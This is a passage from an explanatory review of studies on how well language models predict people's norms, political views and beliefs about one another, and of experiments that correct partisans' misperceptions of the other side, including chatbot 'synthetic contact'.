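Strimling and colleagues found that different models tend to err on the same scenarios. Participants rated the acceptability of reading in church at 6.4 out of 9 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also guessed too low. Participants were perhaps thinking of hymns and prayer books, while the models' estimates fit someone reading a novel during the service. All four models also underestimated how acceptable people find mumbling at the movies, which is the considerate way to talk there, and overestimated how acceptable they find kissing.

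Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated between 0.29 and 0.60, with an average of 0.49. A little of this correlation arises because every model was compared with the same human averages, which contain some chance error. Averaging the estimates of four equally good models whose errors correlate at 0.49 lowers the mean squared error by 38%, compared with 75% if their errors were unrelated. Adding more models with the same correlation could not remove more than about half of the error.

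The follow-up study confirmed this pattern. A model made similar errors each time the researchers ran it, and even different models made similar errors, so averaging helped little. Individual people made larger errors, but these varied from person to person, and averaging people's estimates made them far more accurate. Amin and colleagues also found that mixing models from different companies brought only modest gains and was often less accurate than using the best single model.

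Models can also look better than they are if they are compared with the average of several people while a person is compared with only one other. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measures the gap between models' grades for texts and human grades as an angle, with smaller angles meaning closer matches. It first compared the average of five models with the average of three people, but compared one person with a single colleague, whose own quirks made the match worse. This made the models seem closer to the human consensus than the person was. When both were compared with the same two-person average, the person was closer on the two more subjective grading scales. The paper estimates that even the average of an unlimited number of models would have been 66.5 and 64.6 degrees away on those scales, compared with 64.4 and 63.8 for a single person.

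### Putting people and models together

Because people and models make different mistakes, combining them can work better than adding more of either. The follow-up study on norms found that groups of people and models together did substantially better than groups of only people or only models.

The error formula suggests why. Suppose the seven people from the invented case and the model each get half the weight, and their scatter is unrelated. If both guess too low, the mean squared error falls to about 0.020, compared with 0.0237 for the people alone and 0.0245 for the model alone. If the people are 10 points too low and the model is 15 points too high, most of the bias cancels and the error falls to about 0.005, a typical miss of 7 points. People in the toxicity study tended to guess too low and some models too high, so a mixture might do well there, but Amin and colleagues did not try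 one.

Results from combining people and models on other tasks are mostly encouraging. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that groups of physicians and models diagnosed written cases better than either did alone. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested people and models on headlines that tend to bring out social biases. Majority voting raised people's accuracy from 55% to 61% and the models' from 61% to 65%. Averaging people with all the models gave a result between the two groups. Adding people gave better results than models alone only when they were combined with a selection of strong models.

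Combining human and model predictions does not always help. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and models ranked business ventures by how well they would do. Pairing the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone, and neither did any other pairing of a person with a model. Averaging a strong predictor with much weaker ones usually made the ranking worse. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), people and machines should have different useful information for combining to work, so that their errors are unrelated. Members of a target group may well have such information about how their group reads values, for instance how a phrase sounds to people like them. These studies did not test that on values.

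### What people believe about other people's views

Researchers use the term "second-order beliefs" for what a group's members believe about each other's opinions, as distinct from the opinions themselves. A model that predicts these beliefs could show where people misjudge how much they agree, before anyone runs a survey.

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested this with a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries. The survey had asked whether respondents would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, and what percentage of others in their country they thought would do so. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people believed only 43% were. Four models then estimated people's average guess about others in each country. In the version of the task with the most information,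 the models received facts about the country's people, economy and climate, and the share of people who were actually willing.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most accurate of the four models. On countries held out for testing, its estimates of the average belief were off by 4.6 points, about the same as two statistical regressions fitted to data from the other countries (4.7 and 4.8). Llama 4 Maverick was off by 7.0 points, GPT-4o mini by 13.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 14.8. All four are small or older models, so current ones may do better.

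Powdthavee and Geiger also report that Claude's predictions correlated at 0.77 with the size of the gap between actual and perceived willingness. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the researchers told Claude the actual willingness and subtracted its prediction from that number to get the gap. The error in Claude's prediction of perceived willingness is a better measure of what the model contributed.

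Given only a country's name, Claude missed by 7.6 points and Llama by 8.1. Also giving the models the actual level of willingness reduced both errors to about 5.4 points, but it increased the errors of GPT and Gemini, whose estimates stayed too close to that level. To predict how far people underestimate willingness, a model has to go below the actual level by the right amount. A model can therefore estimate public opinion accurately and still be bad at predicting what the public believes about itself.

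The survey results were already public when the researchers ran the models, so the models could have learned some of the answers in training. The researchers checked this by attaching the wrong country names to the data. The errors barely changed, which suggests that the models were mostly using the facts in the prompt. The predictions were less accurate for poorer countries and for those where fewer people use the internet. Amin and colleagues found a similar weakness for rarer groups.

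Powdthavee and Geiger compared the models with surveys and regressions, but no person tried the task. A fair human rival would be someone in Argentina who estimates what Argentinians, on average, believe about one another. That person would again have to avoid projection, in this case giving their own belief about Argentinians as the answer. But projection might work fairly well here, because the correct answer is a typical person's mistaken belief.

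## In which directions do the models' predictions go wrong?

Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so using several of them does little to correct a shared bias. The direction of that bias matters because users will miss real disagreement if the models predict that everyone reads a post alike, and will see disagreement that isn't there if the models exaggerate how groups differ.

### Expecting others to agree

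Choi, Hong and Kim (2025), in *People will agree what I think*, tested four models for false consensus using the stories that Ross and colleagues wrote for students in the 1970s, including the one about the supermarket commercial. The models played 40 invented students with different names, genders and cultures, and estimated what percentage of the public would make the same choice as the student.

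When the researchers let the models choose, the answers hardly varied. GPT-4 agreed to the commercial when playing each of the 40 students, and Claude 3 Opus refused every time. A test of false consensus needs people who chose each option, so the researchers ran every student twice, telling the model once that the student had agreed and once that the student had refused. The table shows how many points apart the estimates were under the two choices. The figures for people come from Ross and colleagues.

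| | Term paper | Supermarket commercial | Traffic ticket | Vote on space research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.5 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.9 | 40.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 |

The models' gaps average 8 to 14 points, compared with 19 for people, and vary a lot between stories. The 40 students also provide less evidence than 40 people would, because the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' answers and often got the same estimate for student after student.

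A model's "own view" can mean at least three things: the answer it gives when nobody assigns it a role, an answer written into the prompt, or a tendency from training that affects both its answers and its estimates of other people's. Choi and colleagues tested the second. Dawes's defense of projection hardly applies here. The researchers assigned both choices to every student, so the choice carried no information about the public. Even if a model treats the student's choice as one real person's answer, that answer should barely change its estimate, because the model has already learned from the writing of millions of people.

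Choi and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect, and give detailed figures for two stories, each with all four models. Adding an argument for the option the student had rejected lowered the gap in all eight cases and reversed it in five, for example from 25.5 to −29.5 points for Claude on the commercial. This suggests that the estimates follow whatever argument is in the prompt, which doesn't make them more accurate. Adding irrelevant text widened the gap in four cases and clearly narrowed it in only two, although the researchers conclude that it can reduce the effect. Asking the model to reason before estimating worked better, narrowing the gap in six cases. For GPT-4 on the space vote, the gap fell from 20 points to 0.3.

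These models are old, but newer ones can still project their own priorities onto others. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models read transcripts of negotiations over five issues and infer which issue mattered most to one negotiator. Each model also had a private table of the points it could gain itself. Given the same transcripts, the models named the right issue 67% of the time when their table matched the negotiator's priorities and 52% of the time when it opposed them. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

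Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, but when the models themselves negotiated, they recognized this only 37% of the time. A model can therefore overestimate how much someone shares its priorities and still miss a goal they have in common.

At least one newer model no longer projects its own knowledge onto others. Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, gave GPT-5 the kind of task in which Vicki looks for her violin. GPT-5 put almost all the probability on the container where Vicki had left it. But the story determines that answer, unlike a post, which doesn't determine how a stranger will read it.

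A biased estimate of public opinion doesn't prove projection either. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), many models estimated that 60% to 80% or more of Americans had a favorable view of Kamala Harris during the 2024 election, when polls showed a nearly even split. The models may have learned from text that was more favorable to Harris than the public was. Researchers could test for projection by checking whether each model's errors lean towards its own answers over many questions, as Krueger and Clement did with people.

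Projection makes people seem to agree with the model more than they do. Users who share the model's reading will overestimate how many others agree with them, and users who don't may feel more alone than they are. Projection also hides differences between groups, because it pulls the predictions for every group towards the same reading. Users might cause the same effect by telling a model how they read a post before asking how others would read it, although Choi and colleagues did not test this.

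### Exaggerating the distance between parties

Models make the opposite error when they predict the views of political parties. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. On health insurance, for example, respondents placed first themselves and then the two parties on a scale from 1 (a government plan) to 7 (private insurance). Six models also placed the parties, 20 times each.

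The last column below averages the distance between the parties over the nine questions with a seven-point scale.

| | Republicans on health insurance | Democrats on health insurance | Average distance, nine questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party members' own answers | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Where people placed the parties | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Where Llama 2 70B placed them | 7.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Where GPT-3.5 placed them | 6.9 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

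People overestimated the distance by about a third, Llama 2 nearly doubled it, and GPT-3.5 more than tripled it. Jeoung and colleagues measure the exaggeration with a number $\gamma$. If $R$ and $D$ are the true averages for Republicans and Democrats, the predicted average for Republicans is

$$\hat R=R+\gamma(R-D)$$

A $\gamma$ of 0 means no exaggeration, and a $\gamma$ of 1 means the prediction overshoots by the whole distance between the parties. The average $\gamma$ was 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the six models. The average for people was raised mostly by a question about women's rights, on which the parties barely differed, so even a modest error produced a large $\gamma$. On the other nine questions, people averaged only 0.13.

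Two features of the study may make the models look worse than they are. First, models and people were both asked where a party stands, but their answers were scored against what its members think. The parties' politicians may be further apart than their voters, so an answer could be right about the politicians and still lose points. The second feature affects only the models. The survey goes back decades, and the sample sizes suggest that Jeoung and colleagues combined many years of it. People placed the parties as they were at the time, but the models' prompts named no year. If the models described today's parties, and these are further apart than the parties of earlier decades, the difference in dates explains some of the apparent exaggeration.

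The researchers also tested moral values, using a questionnaire on harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Most models overestimated how much Republicans care about loyalty and authority, and exaggerated less on harm and purity. There were no human predictions to compare with the models'. Warning the models about stereotypes, or asking them for reasons, usually lowered their stereotyping scores. But a model also scores high if it repeats one answer for each party, so part of the improvement may come from more varied answers.

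Newer models still exaggerate political differences on some questions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports that political views account for about 10% of the differences between real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but for 60% to 69% of the differences between simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures are 1.5% and up to 67%. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions about vaccine safety were off by an average of 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini were also less accurate for Republicans. The gap in error between the parties was largest for the model whose predictions leaned furthest towards skepticism, so that model probably overstated Republicans' skepticism.

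The models don't always exaggerate. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a chatbot speaking for Republicans was much more accurate about their views on green products than Democrats were.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports errors in both directions. Models played participants in an American deliberation event and rated their agreement with statements, for example that people on the other side "don't know enough." On two of these statements, GPT-5.1's simulated participants began 1.2 and 3.2 points less hostile than the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 10. After a balanced policy briefing, hostility fell by 0.21 points among the real participants but rose by 0.50 among GPT-5.1's. Among Claude Sonnet 4.5's, it fell by 1.04, about five times the real drop. The comparison isn't exact, because the real participants had also discussed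 the issues with one another. But hostility among GPT-5.1's participants also fell by 0.75 points when the researchers replaced the briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, which no theory of persuasion would predict.

Exaggeration leads users to see too much difference between groups, but projection can hide the exaggeration. Suppose a model exaggerates the difference between the parties on health insurance with a $\gamma$ of 0.5 for both, which gives 5.8 for Republicans and 2.2 for Democrats. If it also moves both estimates halfway towards its own answer of 1, they become 3.4 and 1.6. The distance between the parties is now correct at 1.8 points, but both estimates are 1.5 points too low. A test should therefore check each group's average as well as the distance between them.

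### What a group thinks, and what its rivals believe it thinks

Whether an exaggerated picture of a group is an error depends on what the model is asked to predict. It is an error if the user wants to know how Republicans themselves read a post. But a researcher who studies prejudice may want the model to play a Democrat guessing how Republicans read it, and then the model should reproduce Democrats' mistakes.

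A model can confuse the two tasks, because outsiders wrote much of its training text about a group. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) tried to make models answer as members of a group would, including in how they misjudge their rivals. The researchers used models trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, because such models produce more varied voices. The models wrote about 40,000 life stories as interviews, many of them thousands of words long, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. The researchers then matched the invented people to real survey respondents by age, party and other traits, and gave a model each life story before asking it the survey questions.

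One survey asked how willing each party's supporters would be to undermine democracy to help their side. Democrats thought Republicans were much more willing than Republicans did, by 0.445 on the researchers' scale. Mistral Small, an open model, reproduced about a third of this gap when given only a list of demographic facts and 85% when given the life stories. Llama 3.1 70B improved much less, from about a third to 43%. With short descriptions, the simulated partisans misjudged each other less than real partisans do, so a party label doesn't always make a model exaggerate partisans' views.

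Some of the methods failed at the harder task of reproducing what partisans believe the other side thinks of them. Real partisans overestimated how extreme the other side's views of the two parties were. Without the life stories, Llama 3.1 predicted that partisans would underestimate this instead.

A model that closely matches partisans' misperceptions is useful for studying conflict, but its answers about the other side aren't reliable evidence of what that side thinks. To check whether a model is reproducing a group's actual views or its rivals' misperceptions, researchers can compare its answers with the members' own answers and with the rivals' guesses. On health insurance, GPT-3.5 matched neither. It placed Republicans at 6.9, while their own average was 4.9 and the average guess in the survey was 5.1.

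### Too little variety within a group

Models also make the members of a group too similar. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) call this flattening. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), they collected answers from 3,200 people with 16 identities, had models answer as people with those identities, and compared how much each set of answers varied in wording and meaning. Other studies reviewed in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) found that models reproduced average answers fairly well but that their answers varied too little.

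An experiment with abstract art and inkblots comes closer to value reading, because participants describe what they see in something ambiguous. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026), 300 people named the objects, concepts and emotion that an image brought to mind. Other participants predicted the associations of a group, such as Republicans, women or city residents. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B, did both tasks.

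The researchers then asked a model to guess from the words alone which of two groups the words belonged to. Random guessing would be right half the time. For Republicans and Democrats, GPT-4o mini was right 49% of the time with people's real associations, 65% with people's predictions, and 90% with its own predictions. The parties saw much the same things in the images, but people predicted a difference and the model predicted a much larger one. The pattern was similar with Llama as the judge, at 46%, 57% and 84%, which suggests that the result is not only due to GPT-4o mini recognizing its own stereotypes. The models' associations were also less varied than people's within each group. Training the models on participants' real answers did not stop the stereotyping.

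*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) measures variety by the effective number of points on a rating scale that respondents use. If $p_j$ is the share of answers at point $j$, this number is

$$N=2^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j$$

The models averaged 2.8 for Americans, while real Americans scored 4.9. Someone who uses all six points equally often scores 6, and someone who gives one rating half the time and each of two others a quarter of the time scores 2.8. Ahn and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in a large collection of experiments, where the typical spread of a model's answers was about half that of people's. For 28 of the outcomes, the model gave the same answer every time.

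Flattening also makes groups look further apart, even when a model gets the distance between their averages right or underestimates it. In another survey that Kang and colleagues used, Democrats rated Democrats 1.63 points higher than Republicans did. The gap was only 1.26 points when GPT-4o simulated the answers from the same kind of life stories and an analysis of them. But the simulated answers varied too little within each party, with a typical spread around the party's average of 0.35 points, compared with 0.74 among people. If the answers follow bell curves, the two parties' answers overlap by about 27% among people but only 7% in the simulation.

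Newer models still produce too little variety. Wali and Tayyab tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the responses of all five varied much less than those of the real participants. The same was true of Claude Opus 5's predictions in the economic games.

The problem persists when simulated people talk to one another. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of models discussing a puzzle ended up with identical answers more often than groups of people did. On new versions of the puzzle, the models agreed almost completely and were mostly wrong.

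### Expecting people to be rational

Many people would take a sure $4 over a coin flip for $10, even though the flip is worth $5 on average. Someone who always maximizes the expected payoff would choose the flip. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems of this kind, each answered by at least 15 people.

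Reasoning step by step helped GPT-4o predict which option would be more popular, raising the correlation between its predictions and people's real choices from 0.48 to 0.61. But it also made people look far more consistent in choosing the higher expected payoff than they are. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule, while people's real choices correlated with it at only 0.48. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

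For GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning slightly raised the correlation between its predictions and people's real choices, but it also increased the squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. Part of the increase in error arose because, with reasoning, the researchers took a single prediction for each problem. If 60% of people chose an option, the model could only be scored as predicting 100% or 0%. But the results were similar when the researchers asked models for the percentage directly.

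People may make the same mistake. In a second task, models and people judged how strongly someone's choice showed a liking for one kind of candy. For example, choosing one piece of it over two pieces of other kinds is stronger evidence than choosing it over one piece of another kind. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's, and both were close to the ranking one would get by assuming the chooser was perfectly rational. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the gambles, so their study doesn't show whether a person would have done better than the models. They cite earlier research in which people expected others to be closer to neutral about risk than they themselves were, an error in the same direction.

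GPT-4o is now an old model, and it isn't clear whether current models still make this mistake when they predict people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models follow rational choice theory more closely in their own choices when they reason first. If models also expect people to choose as they do, better reasoning could make these predictions worse.

A model that assumes people are rational can mislead users in two directions. It will predict too much agreement among people who want the same thing, because it assumes they will all find the best option. When people's choices differ, it is likely to attribute the difference to what they want, because it leaves little room for haste, habit or confusion. Someone who opposes a disability bill because they misread a headline may then seem to care little about equality.

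## Does correcting beliefs about the other side reduce polarization?

Even a model that perfectly predicted the other side's views would reduce polarization only if people's mistaken beliefs about each other help cause it. Researchers have tested this without AI by telling people what their opponents actually think and measuring what changes.

Suppose a supporter of the disability bill believes its opponents don't care about equality, then learns that most of them do but object to the cost. The supporter now has a more accurate belief, and may also dislike the opponents less, move closer to their position on the bill, or become less willing to break democratic rules to defeat them. Any of these changes can happen without the others.

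### Better figures, slightly warmer feelings

Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked 1,000 Americans what share of each party's supporters belonged to certain groups. On average, respondents thought that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when the true figure was 6%, and that 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when only 2% did. They were also wrong about their own party, but by less. People who followed politics closely tended to be further off.

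The researchers then ran two online experiments, with 1,036 and 821 people. Some participants estimated what share of the other party belonged to each of four groups and then saw the correct figures. Others only made the estimates, and a control group did neither until later. In the second experiment, participants who had seen the figures answered the same questions again at the end. Their average error fell from 27.7 points to 6.1.

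Feelings changed much less. In the first experiment, partisans in the control group rated their dislike of the other party at an average of 73 out of 100, compared with 68 among those who only made estimates and 67 among those who also saw the correct figures. Most of the improvement came from answering the questions. Ahler and Sood suggest that writing down a number makes people notice how implausible their picture of the other party is. In the second experiment, seeing the correct figures lowered social distance (for example, unhappiness about a relative marrying a supporter of the other party) by 2.5 points compared with the control group, an effect barely distinguishable from zero.

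### Less suspicion of the other side's motives

People also misjudge how the other side sees them. In *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, Lees and Cikara (2019) told Democrats and Republicans about political moves, such as one party trying to make a governor from the other party disclose tax returns. In a sample of 536 people matched to the US population, participants overestimated how much the other party's supporters would dislike what the participants' own party was doing.

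In a later experiment, 1,122 people made such a prediction and then rated, on a 100-point scale, how far the other party was deliberately obstructing the process. Those who saw the other party's real average reaction before rating gave ratings about 4 points lower than those who saw only a reminder of their own prediction. Also showing people their own party's average reaction made no clear difference.

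In *The general fault in our fault lines* (2021), Ruggeri, Većkalov and colleagues repeated two of these experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using a group division that mattered locally. They found broadly the same overestimates, and correcting them again made people think less badly of the other group's motives. This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to American parties. But people can come to believe that their opponents are less obstructive without liking them any better.

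Correcting beliefs about opponents' morality has had similar effects. Neuroscience News' *Overestimation of Opponents’ Immorality Fuels Political Divide* describes a study in which Democrats and Republicans overestimated how many of their opponents approve of wrongs such as theft and animal abuse. Learning the truth made participants dehumanize their opponents less and take more interest in working with them.

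### Support for democratic rules

Some people may tolerate violence or election cheating because they believe the other side is ready to use them. Mernyk, Pink and colleagues tested this idea in surveys and experiments with 4,741 people in total (*Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, 2022). Partisans greatly overestimated their rivals' support for violence, and correcting this mistake lowered their own support for it.

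In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) compared such corrections with other approaches. They chose 25 treatments from 252 proposals and tested them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. The table shows the effects, in points on scales from 0 to 100, of four treatments about the other party's views and one that appeals to a shared identity.

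| | Dislike of the other party | Support for undemocratic practices | Support for partisan violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the control group | 68.1 | 26.5 | 10.8 |
| Learning how little the other party supports undemocratic acts | Lower | −5.8 | −1.6 |
| Watching partisans learn that the other side is less extreme and dehumanizes them less than they thought | Lower | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| Guessing the parties' policy views and getting feedback from a chatbot | −3.3 | No clear drop | No clear drop |
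| Learning that the other party wouldn't accept disasters, such as many COVID-19 deaths, to win an election | Lower | Higher | No clear drop |
| Reading that most Americans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of conflict | −10.2 | Higher | No clear drop |

The correction about undemocratic acts reduced participants' own support for such acts by about a fifth, more than any other treatment. Corrections were less effective at reducing dislike. The treatment that reduced dislike most was a video of British people bonding despite political disagreements, which lowered it by 10.5 points without giving any figures about what each side thinks.

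Measuring dislike can't replace measuring support for democracy. The exhausted-majority message was one of the most effective treatments for reducing dislike, but it raised support for undemocratic practices. Across all 25 treatments, effects on dislike correlated at only 0.25 with effects on support for undemocratic practices, and at −0.02 with effects on support for violence. Academics who forecast the results expected both correlations to be about 0.46. Dislike is still relevant to democracy, because treatments that reduced it also tended to make people less willing to vote for candidates from their own party who had broken democratic rules.

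People can also misjudge their own side. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes studies by You and Lee in which partisans felt more pressure from their own party to hate the other side than most members personally wanted. Correcting this belief lowered affective polarization and support for violence.

### Does misperception cause dislike, or dislike misperception?

Random assignment makes these experiments better evidence about causes than surveys are. If people who see correct figures feel warmer towards the other side than people who don't, the figures probably caused the difference. But that difference doesn't show how much of the existing dislike comes from mistaken beliefs. In Ahler and Sood's experiments, correct figures removed more than three quarters of the error in participants' estimates, while dislike stayed at 67 out of 100. Mistakes about who belongs to a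 party seem to explain only a small part of the hostility towards it.

Dislike might also lead people to give unflattering answers about the other party. To test whether people were doing this on purpose, Ahler and Sood paid some participants extra for every estimate within five points of the truth. Those participants' estimates were just as wrong, so people probably weren't deliberately exaggerating to insult the other party. They may still have been quicker to believe bad things about people they disliked. In a survey of Californians, those with the most distorted picture of the other party scored 14 points higher on social distance than those with the least distorted. The difference fell to 8 points after the researchers accounted for party, strength of partisanship and feelings about the groups in question.

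Beliefs about the other side and dislike of it may influence each other. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* describes a vicious circle in which exaggerated beliefs about the other side's wickedness go along with hostility towards it. Researchers could test the less studied direction, the effect of dislike on beliefs, by reducing dislike without giving any figures, then asking people to estimate what the other side thinks. The video of British people bonding would be a good treatment, but the eight outcomes Voelkel and colleagues measured don't include such estimates.

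The most serious challenge to corrections comes from Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*. They surveyed 9,810 people repeatedly and found that perceptions of the other party varied a lot over time. They conclude that people hold these perceptions too weakly for them to cause much hostility. But someone with a steady sense that opponents are dangerous might guess that 40% of them support violence one month and 60% the next, because they don't know how to turn that feeling into a percentage.

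Dias and colleagues reviewed 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and judged the evidence that corrections reduce polarization to be weak. In their own experiments, with 2,846 people, they changed participants' beliefs about the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices. This had no consistent effect on participants' dislike of the other party or on their own support for violence or undemocratic practices.

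Some of these results may conflict less with the megastudy than they seem to. Given how much dislike varied in the megastudy's control group, an experiment needs about 600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.3-point drop. Dias and colleagues could have missed a drop of that size, depending on how they divided their participants. Ahler and Sood had fewer than 300 partisans per group, so their estimates are also imprecise. Sample size is a weaker explanation for the result on undemocratic practices, because about 250 people per group would be enough to detect the megastudy's 5.8-point drop.

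### When the truth is less flattering

Participants in most correction experiments get good news, because researchers choose subjects on which people are too pessimistic. Lees and Cikara found that people are not always too pessimistic. When a party proposed something that would benefit its rivals, its supporters predicted the rivals' reaction fairly well. In another experiment, men and women predicted how the other sex would react to changes such as opening a single-sex school choir to everyone. Women overestimated men's dislike of the changes. Men's predictions about women were not reliably wrong, because women disliked the changes more than men did, so an accurate correction would have given the men little good news.

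Correcting people's beliefs about the other party's reaction also worked better the more they had overestimated how negative it would be. Each extra 10 points of overestimation was associated with a further 2.7-point drop in the obstruction rating after the correction. If this relationship is linear, the correction would have no effect on people whose overestimate was about 15 points smaller than average, and would make people with even smaller overestimates more suspicious. This is an extrapolation, because Lees and Cikara report only the overall pattern.

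Learning how the other party really feels may not reassure people much. In a survey described in *Why partisans feel hated*, Democrats rated their warmth towards Republicans at 19 out of 100 on average, and Republicans rated theirs towards Democrats at 18. Most respondents thought the other party liked theirs even less. A correction would tell them that the other party dislikes them somewhat less than they think, but still intensely.

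According to the news report *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), Dias and colleagues gave some participants false figures that made the other party look worse. The participants' perceptions changed, but their dislike and their support for violence did not. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to publish accurate but unwelcome figures. It is also evidence against the idea that correcting beliefs reduces dislike, because if better beliefs reduced it, worse ones should increase it.

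An average can also hide the members of a party who agree with the other side. In surveys and experiments with 9,405 people, Dias, Lelkes and Pearl found that partisans vastly underestimate how much views vary within each party (summarized in Lewis, 2024, *All Sides*). If 60% of a party opposes a bill, people in the other party might be more interested to learn about the 40% who don't.

### How long corrections last

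Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 participants again about two weeks later. Among treatments that had worked at first, the effect on dislike had shrunk to 32% of its original size on average. The effect on support for partisan violence had shrunk to 53%, and the effect on support for undemocratic practices, where the best correction had done well, to 7%. These averages cover all kinds of treatments, so they don't show whether corrections fade faster than other approaches.

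Lees and Cikara found that correcting participants' beliefs had no detectable effect on their suspicion of the other party a week later. The study could have missed a small effect, because about a quarter of participants did not return and the follow-up questions were about obstruction in general instead of the proposal participants had read about.

Outside an experiment, people also hear from others who dispute the correction. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) showed some participants information that challenged the correction or told a conflicting story. Among them, the correction had no effect on support for undemocratic practices or violence. This may be a bigger problem than the effect fading over time, because a government or newspaper can repeat a correction but can't stop a party from contradicting it.

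### Arguing the other side's case

People can try to argue for their opponents' views instead of hearing about them. In an Ideological Turing Test, judges try to tell who holds a view and who is pretending to. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, ran one with 203 participants from a university's volunteer pool and undergraduate courses, on issues such as abortion law. Participants were randomly assigned to argue for their own side or the opposite side. Of the 203, 153 debated someone in an anonymous chat and 50 only wrote out their arguments. Participants earned more money or course credit if the judges, who were other participants, found them both convincing and sincere.

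The researchers measured participants' positions on the issue and how warmly they felt towards people who disagreed with them. The table shows how much more people changed if they argued for the opposite side than if they argued for their own. Positive numbers mean warmer feelings, or a shift away from the participant's original position.

| | Right afterwards | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
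| Warmth, writing | 0.56 | −0.13 |
| Warmth, debate | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Position, writing | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Position, debate | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Four of the figures are distinguishable from zero: the first for warmth after writing, both for position after writing, and the first for position after debate. Gamba and colleagues conclude that arguing for the opposite side in a debate reduces animosity for longer than writing does. They base this on the finding that participants felt reliably warmer two weeks after doing so than before they took part. But people who had argued for their own side in a debate also felt somewhat warmer, and the difference of 0.21 between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

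The comparison between writing and debate has a further problem, because the researchers did not assign them at random. They held the debates in fall 2023 and spring 2024, and the writing sessions shortly after the November 2024 US presidential election. The size of the changes in warmth is also hard to judge, because the paper describes a 0-to-100 thermometer but calls the measure ordinal and reports average changes of less than one unit.

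The evidence that people changed their positions is stronger. Two weeks later, those who wrote for the opposite side had moved 0.73 points from their original position on a five-point scale, and those who debated for it had moved 0.50. Arguing for a view may do more to make people agree with it than to make them like the people who hold it. None of the correction experiments above tested whether people changed their own policy views.

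Participants who convinced the judges also did not change more than the others. The judges decided whether an argument seemed sincere, but nobody checked whether people who hold the view would recognize the argument as their own. A participant could therefore win by repeating a stereotype that the judges shared.

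## What happens when an AI speaks for the other side?

In most experiments on correcting beliefs about the other party, participants read figures about that party. An AI can instead answer questions as if it were a member. A Democrat could ask a simulated Republican why so many Republicans oppose a climate law, object to the answer and get a reply. This resembles perspective-getting, except that no Republican takes part, so what the user learns depends on how the model represents Republicans.

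Psychologists have long studied whether contact between groups reduces prejudice. Benjamin Lira Luttges and colleagues use the term "synthetic contact" for a conversation with a chatbot that represents the other group. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports five studies of it, with 3,960 American Democrats and Republicans in total.

The first study, with 608 people, measured how much people want to avoid such conversations. Participants repeatedly chose between talking about immigration for three minutes with someone from the other party and writing about their own death. The researchers adjusted the length of the writing until both options seemed equally unpleasant, and participants had to do whichever they chose last. On average, they would accept 9.65 minutes of writing to avoid a human opponent, but only 5.06 minutes to avoid a chatbot. The medians were much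 closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes. A typical participant therefore minded the two partners about equally, and most of the difference comes from a minority who badly wanted to avoid a person.

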